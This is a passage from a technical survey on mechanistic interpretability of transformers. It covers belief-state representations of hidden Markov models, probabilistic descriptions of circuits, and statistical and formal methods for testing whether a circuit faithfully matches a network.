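```
state = draw({1: 0.5, 2: 0.5})
for token in text:
    state = draw({state: 0.9, 3 - state: 0.1})
    observe(token, {"A": 0.8, "B": 0.2} if state == 1
                   else {"A": 0.2, "B": 0.8})
```

At each token, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9. State 1 mostly emits A and state 2 mostly emits B. Running 1,000 copies of the program shows how conditioning works. When the first token arrives, about 500 copies are in each state. If the token is A, `observe` keeps 80% of the copies in state 1 and 20% of those in state 2, leaving about 400 and 100. The probability that the source is in state 1 is therefore 400/500, or 0.8.

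### Two meanings of randomness

A researcher could use a program like this to describe the random process that a network has learned to infer. The network computes which state the process is probably in.

The randomness could also record the researcher's own uncertainty about a mechanism that is itself fixed:

```
reach = draw({"last token": 0.7, "last three tokens": 0.3})
```

If this line describes a previous-token head, the 0.7 is a degree of confidence, which further experiments should push towards 0 or 1. The head doesn't pick a reach at random each time it runs. A shared language would need separate keywords for a `draw` that happens on each run and a `draw` that records uncertainty about the circuit, because a reader who mistook the second for the first would expect the head to behave differently from one run to the next. Almost all the research so far concerns the first kind.

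### Updating a belief

The program above is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a source whose hidden state changes at random in a way that depends only on its current state. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an observer should give to the hidden states after reading the text so far. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $x$. If $b$ is the current belief, written as a row, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the belief after reading $x$ is

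$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

For the two-state source,

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.72 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.18 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad T^{(B)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.18 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.72 \end{bmatrix}.$$

After one A, the belief is (0.8, 0.2). If the next token is B, $b\,T^{(B)}$ is (0.148, 0.208). Its entries add up to 0.356, and dividing by that total gives a new belief of (0.42, 0.58). The total is also the probability of B under the old belief, so the same calculation predicts the next token.

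A good predictor has to remember more than its next-token probabilities. For example, a source might emit two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but a predictor that forgets the first bit can't predict the third.

### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a transformer trained to predict such a source should represent the belief states. The main test was Mess3, an HMM with three states and three tokens. It stays in its current state 90% of the time and emits that state's most likely token 85% of the time. A belief over the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own rule,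 and applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself.

They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on text from Mess3 and recorded its activations on every possible input. They then used linear regression to fit a map $b \approx Wa + c$ from the final-layer activation $a$ to the correct belief $b$. The activations reproduced the fractal in detail when projected onto the triangle with this map.

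Fitting 64 numbers to a chosen shape can produce a match by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, each belief corresponds to a different set of next-token probabilities, so the experiment can't show which of the two the network stores. The source of random and dependent bits separates the two, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. For that source, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). However, the regression worked only on the combined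 activations of all layers, and no single layer contained the whole belief.

Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs, so good prediction doesn't guarantee the pattern they found. They had not tested whether their network contains a circuit that updates the beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

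The exact update processes tokens one at a time, but an attention head processes all earlier tokens at once and can only add up what it copies from them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 deals with this limit.

For each token, the head writes a vector that points towards one corner of the triangle. Its attention is multiplied by a constant factor of about $1 - 3x$ with each step back, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, so the factor is 0.55 when $x = 0.15$. The head in effect starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only evidence.

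In the two-state example, the factor is 0.8 and a current A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.3. After A and then B, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44, close to the exact 0.42. After two As, it is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04, which is impossible for a probability (the exact value is 0.92). In the trained model, the MLP corrects the sum. The activations form a different fractal before the MLP and the correct one after it, though Piotrowski and colleagues don't fully explain how the MLP does this.

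The theory also predicted that one head would not be enough when $x$ is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a token's influence should switch sign with each step back. A single head can't reproduce this because attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head predicted these sources poorly, while models with two used the second head to write in the opposite direction. This is the clearest case in which belief states helped researchers identify the components that compute them, but it covers one family of sources and a very small network.

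### Several sources at once

A joint belief about several things could need many more dimensions than separate beliefs about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources and encoded their joint output as one of 432 tokens. A belief about all five together varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the five beliefs lay in subspaces nearly at right angles. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs slightly wrong, models still learned the ten-dimensional version first and used more dimensions only later in training. In these experiments, though, each source's belief matches its next-output probabilities one to one, as in Mess3.

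The sources can also react to one another. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the output of two interacting agents and again found a separate subspace for each. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the output about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new combination, though such replacements worked less well for some other processes. A description could therefore consist of several small programs, one for each source. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two interacting agents can reproduce any process that has two output streams, so a good two-agent description doesn't show that two agents produced the data.

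### Belief states in language models

Language models can learn an unfamiliar HMM from the prompt alone. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 20,000-letter sequences from 40 different HMMs. Once the models' predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. Doing this in the later layers moved the model's output to the prediction that the new belief implied, sometimes with the same accuracy as the unaltered model's predictions. Inserting a random belief did not move the output towards that prediction.

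Next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so changing the belief changes them too. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the change in these probabilities alone could be causing the change in output. They also selected HMMs that the models predicted well.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied similar data and concluded that language models don't perform optimal step-by-step inference. They compared 12 models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 HMMs, then examined the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. For HMMs whose hidden state changes slowly, a probe could read the belief in the first few layers, but replacing the entire activation there had no useful effect on the prediction. Replacement also failed in OLMo-2-1B, even though the probe worked well. A weighted combination of the last few tokens best accounted for the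 models' behaviour. In the main comparison it used four tokens, and inserting its values changed the output more than inserting those of two rival algorithms.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Balcells and colleagues' measurements, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five tokens. Their control for short memory compared the full HMMs with sources that have a memory of at most one token, so it doesn't rule out a four-token window. Dai and colleagues, meanwhile, found that inserting the exact belief in later layers also steered the output. A belief calculated from the last few tokens is often close to the exact one, so both descriptions can fit the same activations.

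The second kind of randomness is well suited to this dispute. A researcher could write a program that chooses between "four-token window" and "full belief tracking" at random, and revise the probabilities after each experiment. Dai and colleagues narrow the candidates to three classes of algorithm but don't assign probabilities to them, and no published circuit description seems to do so.

### Transformers as Bayesian networks

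Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes a much broader claim. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain statements, with numbers that say how each depends on others. Belief propagation calculates the probability of each statement by passing messages between neighbours, and is exact if the graph has no loops. When two independent messages give a statement probabilities $p$ and $q$, and there is no other evidence, the combined probability is

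$$\sigma\big(\ell(p) + \ell(q)\big) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}, \qquad \text{where } \ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the inverse of $\ell$. Messages of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.73. In Coppola's account, attention gathers the messages and the MLP combines them.

According to the general theorem, every transformer with sigmoid MLPs, whatever its weights, performs one round of belief propagation per layer. The proof treats token positions as the statements of a graph, attention weights as its connections and MLP weights as its numbers. Coppola calls the proof "definitional", because the graph is built to match the network. The theorem holds equally for random weights, so we can't use it to find out what a particular model has learned from training. It also doesn't define what any statement in the graph means. The formula in the theorem applies $\ell$ to each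 message before adding them, a step that the ordinary sigmoid MLP defined in the same paper lacks.

In a second, more specific theorem, Coppola shows that a transformer with weights chosen by hand performs exact belief propagation on any graph supplied as input. Coppola verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each token has eight numbers, which hold a probability, the strengths of a connection and the labels that attention uses to find neighbours. Coppola concludes that such a network can't hallucinate on a graph without loops, where "hallucinate" means to give a probability other than the one implied by the supplied knowledge. The network's answers can still be false if that knowledge is false.

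The evidence from training is much narrower. A transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to calculate the probabilities for graphs with two variables, with an average error of 0.00075 on new examples. It used ReLU, and Coppola accepts that its internal steps need not match belief propagation. Another experiment, on 500 graphs with loops, ran the belief propagation algorithm with no transformer. These results don't show that a trained language model performs belief propagation over statements that a person could name.

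### Extracting automata and probabilistic programs

The belief-state experiments start from a known HMM and look for its belief states in the network. Extraction has to start from the network and recover a model, and the most developed methods produce probabilistic automata. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) defines such an automaton as a finite set of states joined by arrows, each with a token and a probability. The probabilities on the arrows out of a state, plus the probability of stopping there, add up to 1. A string's probability is found by multiplying the probabilities along each path that spells it, then adding the results. In the deterministic version, the current state and the next token determine the next state, so a reader of the text always knows the state and doesn't need a belief over several.

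Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, extract deterministic automata by querying a trained network for the probabilities of whole strings and calculating next-token probabilities from the results. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies automaton learning to language models whose output is restricted by another automaton, with small case studies on digits and on the words "man" and "woman". These automata reproduce a network's behavior but do not map to its parts. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats automata as a guide to the function of a model's states, not their structure, because those states are continuous and distributed.

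*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) takes a related approach to describing how a network learns from examples in its prompt. It models a transformer as a Bayesian mixture of two predictors, one that memorised its training tasks and one that generalises. The mixture consistently predicted the transformers' next-token behaviour in three settings, over hundreds of training runs. This model is close to a two-line probabilistic program, but the researchers supplied both predictors.

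No general method exists for extracting a probabilistic program from a trained transformer. The program-recovery methods reviewed in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) all produce RASP or other discrete programs. Even a perfect method would have to choose among infinitely many HMMs that can generate the same text. For ordinary language, Shai and colleagues expected in 2024 that the full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store only a compressed version.

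### Graded claims without a mechanism

A probabilistic description of induction could say how confident the model should be that a text is repeating itself:

```
repeating = draw({True: 0.8, False: 0.2})
next      = draw(followers(current)) if repeating else draw(usual)
```

After "abaca", `followers` gives "b" and "c" a probability of one half each, whereas a RASP program has to choose between them. Researchers can also check whether the 0.8 is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of such texts continue the repetition. They can then compare the program's whole distribution with the network's, which is a stricter test than comparing only their top predictions. D-RASP programs output probabilities too, but they have no variable for what the network is uncertain about.

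The program does not refer to a previous-token head or any other part of the network. A probe could supply part of the alignment map by showing where the network represents the probability of `repeating`. For the program to describe a circuit, researchers would still have to find the heads and neurons that calculate this probability, as Piotrowski and colleagues partly did for Mess3.

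## Testing a description by intervention

The score that a description gets when researchers intervene on the network depends on four choices:

- the inputs
- the replacement, meaning which activations change and what values they take
- the output measure, such as the margin between two names
- the threshold at which a score counts as a pass

### Four properties of a circuit

Let $M$ be the whole network and $C$ the circuit. Write $F(S)$ for the average output measure when the components in $S$ run normally and the experimenter ablates the rest. Researchers commonly test four properties:

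- **Sufficiency:** the circuit can do the task alone, so $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. Most papers call this faithfulness. The usual test corrupts everything outside the circuit, which *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes can be more than 95% of the model's connections.
- **Necessity:** the network can't do the task without the circuit, so $F(M \setminus C)$ is low.
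- **Completeness:** the circuit and the network respond alike to further damage, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every component $v$ in the circuit matters at least sometimes, so there is some set $K$ of other components for which $F(C \setminus K)$ and $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ differ substantially.

Consider a network with three heads. Head A adds 4 to the margin. Head B is a backup that adds 4 if A writes nothing, and otherwise adds 0. Head D has no effect on the margin. The intact network's margin is 4.

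| Proposed circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, margin 4 | No, B takes over | No, without A the circuit gives 0 and the network 4 | Yes |
| B | Yes, margin 4 | No, A still works | No, without B the circuit gives 0 and the network 4 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes, margin 4 | Yes, margin 0 without them | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes, margin 4 | Yes, margin 0 without them | Yes | No, D never matters |

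B is sufficient even though it does nothing when the network runs normally, because the test switches off A. The third row shows why the definition of minimality needs the set $K$, since removing either A or B from that circuit changes nothing until the other is gone. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a common shortcut of ablating random components of the circuit to see whether the behaviour changes. Removing one head at a time here would wrongly suggest that both were dispensable.

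Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit came closer to the full model's margin, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. But the researchers could easily show that it was incomplete. When they knocked out whole classes of heads from both the full model and the simpler circuit, the full model did much better. Nobody can test completeness exhaustively, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

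This kind of redundancy also misleads automated searches. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incomplete circuits to "OR gates", where either of two components is enough. Corrupting one of them in a normal run has no effect, so a search that only does this can miss that component. The paper proposes also restoring components one at a time in a corrupted run, where either one can bring the behaviour back. Both tests could still miss a strict backup like B, because its activation in a normal run is zero and restoring that value does not bring the behaviour back. B can be detected only by removing A first.

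Sufficiency can also conflict with keeping the circuit small. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, while a random set of about the same size kept none of it on one type of prompt. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model.

### How the choices change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, split the choice of replacement into six settings:

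1. the size of the parts, such as heads, neurons or sparse features
2. whether to change a part's whole output or only what it sends along one connection
3. the new value, such as zero, an average or an activation from another input
4. the token positions
5. whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
6. whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination.

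The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular positions, although the hypothesis was about connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages and ablating at every position each lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

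A circuit's score also depends on whether we average the margins before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The average margins are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

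Whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on which of these methods we use to test it. Miller and colleagues showed this on the Tracr model that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x", whose mechanism is known. One of its heads uses only the token positions from the input. Positions are the same on every input, so replacing the value of the connection from the input to this head with its value from another input does no harm, but setting it to zero breaks the model. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zeroing. Three automated search methods had seemed unable to recover the known circuit fully, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of replacement that the searches used.

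### Comparing two circuits

Researchers often claim that two models share a circuit. They usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Sheng and Fu (2026) tested such claims in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers with about 416 million parameters trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, with random names and irrelevant premises, so that differences between circuits would not come from changes in the task.

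Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections of a certain type in the extracted circuit. The lists had an overlap of 0.666, but this was weak evidence of a shared mechanism because many heads had tied scores and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

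Claims about a circuit's size or function can be reproducible even when claims about which heads it contains are not. The researchers extracted three kinds of circuit, from a compact core to a much broader graph, and varied how they extracted each kind. For each kind, the ranking of three training regimes by circuit size stayed the same. They also removed components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its individual steps. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual steps stayed above 99%.

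### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary for a task without revealing much about that task, because the network may need the same components for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition and science questions.

They first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by taking the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The scores came from EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each component would change the output. The task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Li and Subramani then measured two properties:

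- **Consistency** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Specificity** compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other tasks.

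| Units | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same mix of components, so the circuits passed a reasonable test of necessity. But removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse features behaved much like neurons, so they did not combine specificity with consistency across prompts.

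The search method also affected which circuit was found more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits that EAP-IG and a second attribution method found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23.

### Several mechanisms behind one task

Most circuit searches average their scores over a dataset and return a single circuit, which assumes that the model handles every example the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing two tasks, addition and identifying which object was in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on addition alone had a sufficiency score of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes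 and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high sufficiency score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 cases, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because when only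 one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other.

Their remedy is to record which connections matter for each example, cluster the examples by these records, and find a circuit for each cluster. The clusters mostly separated the two variants in all 7 of the clearest cases, and in 4 of those the resulting circuits were also clearly different. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clusters are therefore better treated as hypotheses about where a description stops applying than as a list of mechanisms.

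### How much the circuit depends on the sample

A circuit found on one sample of prompts is an estimate, and another sample might give a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement and repeating the whole search on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap between two of these circuits was 0.561. If each had 100 connections, they would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799.

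Some of the variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of corrupting a connection typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The settings of the search can matter even more. On one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only 3, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which is well above their own average.

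### An interval that allows early stopping

Even with a fixed circuit, a score from a limited number of trials is uncertain. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts by defining what the score estimates. The researcher states a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

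The score could record whether an interchange intervention gave the predicted answer, or how much of a behaviour a patch restored. If the researcher fixes the number of trials $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the observed average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. Suppose a circuit averages 0.93 over 1,000 trials and we want 95% confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$. The margin of error is $\sqrt{3.689/2000} = 0.043$, and the interval runs from 0.887 to 0.973. This is not enough to claim that the true average is at least 0.90. If the average stayed at 0.93, the claim would need about 2,050 trials.

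A researcher who checks the interval after every batch and stops when it looks good has many chances to be wrong, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that with 95% probability all contain the true value, however often the researcher checks. The simplest version replaces $\delta$ at trial $n$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these values add up to $\delta$ over all possible stopping points. In the example, the margin of error after 1,000 trials grows from 0.043 to 0.095.

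A more efficient version sets up a betting game for each possible average $m$. A gambler starts with 1 unit, and each trial multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$, where the stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier trials. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out $m$ once the money reaches 20 units. For example, if every score is 0.97 and we test $m = 0.90$ with a stake of 0.5, each trial multiplies the money by 1.035, so it passes 20 units after 88 trials.

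Asiaee tested this on indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, restoring a circuit's heads in a corrupted run and measuring how much of the name margin this recovered. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 trials to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875. A circuit of 3 heads reached the same standard after 110 trials. The guarantee is therefore about how precisely recovery is measured, since a circuit that omits most of the mechanism can also pass. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

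The result still depends on the choice of interventions. Asiaee tested a pruned image classifier by randomly swapping the values of its hidden units with values from another image. The pruned network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Two other common practices need corrections:

- **Looking for failures.** A researcher can focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, but has to give those trials less weight so that the average still refers to $\Pi$. In Asiaee's tests, this was no faster on average than random sampling.
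- **Picking the best of many.** Someone who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best should divide $\delta$ by 144. With 1,000 trials fixed in advance, the margin of error for each head rises from 0.043 to 0.066.

### Certifying a circuit against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different, which is that small changes to the dataset would not change the circuit. Their method can use any circuit search:

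1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset and delete each example from each copy with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, after allowing for sampling error. Exclude it if the search leaves it out equally often.
4. Otherwise abstain, which also keeps the component out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

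$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

With the default settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. If someone replaces one example, the 60% of copies that delete that example are unaffected. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%. The theorem states that the decision stays the same, but this argument shows only that the majority stays the same, so a rerun that again required 95% could abstain. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger datasets, which by the formula requires deleting about 99% of the examples from each copy.

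Dropping unstable components made circuits smaller. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the ordinary one's 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits scored 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. However, the researchers tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The certificate doesn't concern accuracy, so the method will certify a wrong component if the search reliably picks it.

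### What to record with each claim

Sheng and Fu ask authors to state the extraction and tie-breaking rules and the random baseline. Asiaee asks for both distributions, the score and any adaptive sampling. The record below combines these items with the settings from Miller and colleagues, and a language for circuits could attach such a record to each claim. This one describes an invented test of the indirect-object circuit, using the numbers from the worked interval.

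| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | These 26 heads are sufficient for the task |
| Network | GPT-2 small, with a checksum of the weights |
| Alignment map | A list of heads and token positions |
| Inputs | 15 sentence templates with random names, plus the generator and its seed |
| What changes | In a normal run, the output of every head outside the circuit, with MLP layers left alone |
| Replacement | Each head's average over sentences of the same template with three other names |
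| Measure | The circuit's name margin as a share of the full model's on each prompt, limited to between 0 and 1, then averaged |
| Threshold | 0.90, chosen before the test |
| Controls | Random sets of 26 heads, and no heads at all |
| Sampling | 1,000 new prompts, with the number fixed in advance |
| Result | 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.887 to 0.973, so not certified |
| Search | The method, its settings, its tie-breaking rule and the prompts it used |
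| Stability | The circuit's average overlap across 100 resampled datasets |

A claim that the same heads are necessary would need a separate record, because testing necessity involves changing the heads inside the circuit. The record for a completeness claim would also need to include the subsets tested and whether the researchers chose them at random or searched for subsets that would count against the claim, as in the greedy search on the indirect-object circuit.

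## Proving that a description matches the network

Asiaee's intervals concern averages, so a circuit with a certified average recovery of 0.90 can still fail badly on a few inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports a similar problem with circuits for closing brackets in a model the size of GPT-2 small. One circuit chose the right bracket on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, selected on 512 prompts, got 255 of the next 256 right. Somani reached a perfect score on new prompts only with a circuit that explains very little, because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

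A proof makes a claim about every input in a stated domain $D$:

$$\text{for every } x \in D, \quad \text{description}(x) = \text{network}(x).$$

A single counterexample refutes it, however many other inputs agree.

### Checking each translation

Compiler engineers face a similar choice between testing and proof. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly can take years, and changing the compiler can invalidate the proof. In translation validation, a separate checker instead compares each compiled program with its source, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

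Suppose a compiler simplifies `x * 2 / 2` to `x` on 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and then wrap around to 0. The checker gives an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver a formula that is true when the two results differ. The solver either finds a value of `x` that satisfies the formula or proves that there is none. Here it might return 128, because doubling 128 wraps around to 0, and half of 0 is 0. A proof that no such value exists would show that this translation is correct, but not that the compiler's other translations are.

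The approach suits interpretability because the tools that produce descriptions are hard to trust. Huang and colleagues' decompiler relies on pruning and further training, and Hayes and colleagues ask a language model to write their programs. If a checker can prove that a description matches the network, it doesn't matter how the description was produced.

### Bounding a network over a region

Neural network verifiers can check continuous regions of inputs, which contain too many points to test one by one. They calculate limits that the network's output can't exceed anywhere in the region.

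A network might compute $f(x) = x + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, while the circuit describing it computes $g(x) = x$ and leaves out the second term. For inputs between 0 and 1, $f$ lies between 0 and 1.1 and $g$ between 0 and 1, so these bounds alone show only that $f - g$ is between −1 and 1.1. A verifier that tracks how both functions depend on the same $x$ can cancel the shared $x$ term and prove that the difference is between 0 and 0.1.

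For networks made of linear maps and ReLUs, a verifier can determine exactly whether a claim holds, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time needed may grow exponentially with network size. Faster verifiers use looser bounds, so they can fail to prove a true claim, though they never certify a false one. The record of a claim therefore needs three possible results: proved, refuted (with a counterexample input), and unknown.

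### Circuits that hold over a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) pairs a network with a copy reduced to the circuit and uses a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. It defines two guarantees.

For robustness to inputs, both copies receive the same input $z$, and everything outside the circuit keeps fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit passes if

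$$\|f_{\text{circuit}}(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_{\text{network}}(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

A circuit is robust to patched values if its output on a fixed input $x$ stays within $\delta$ of the full network's output on $x$ when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with the network's activations on any other input in the region. This amounts to an interchange intervention with every source in the region, so the researcher no longer has to choose between zeros, averages and sampled values.

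Hadad and colleagues tested small image networks that researchers commonly use to compare verifiers. They searched for circuits by removing components one at a time, accepting each removal if the outputs stayed close enough. One version checked the outputs on sampled inputs, and the other used a verifier. The middle columns below give the share of sampling-based circuits that met each guarantee. For patched values, those circuits came from a search that used zeros.

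| Images | Network | Robust to inputs | Robust to patched values | Average size of verified circuits (inputs / patched values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 58.0% | 15.8 / 17.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 46.4% | 19.2 / 65.6 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 38.0% | 29.6 / 34.3 |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 57.1% | 6.8 / 5.4 |

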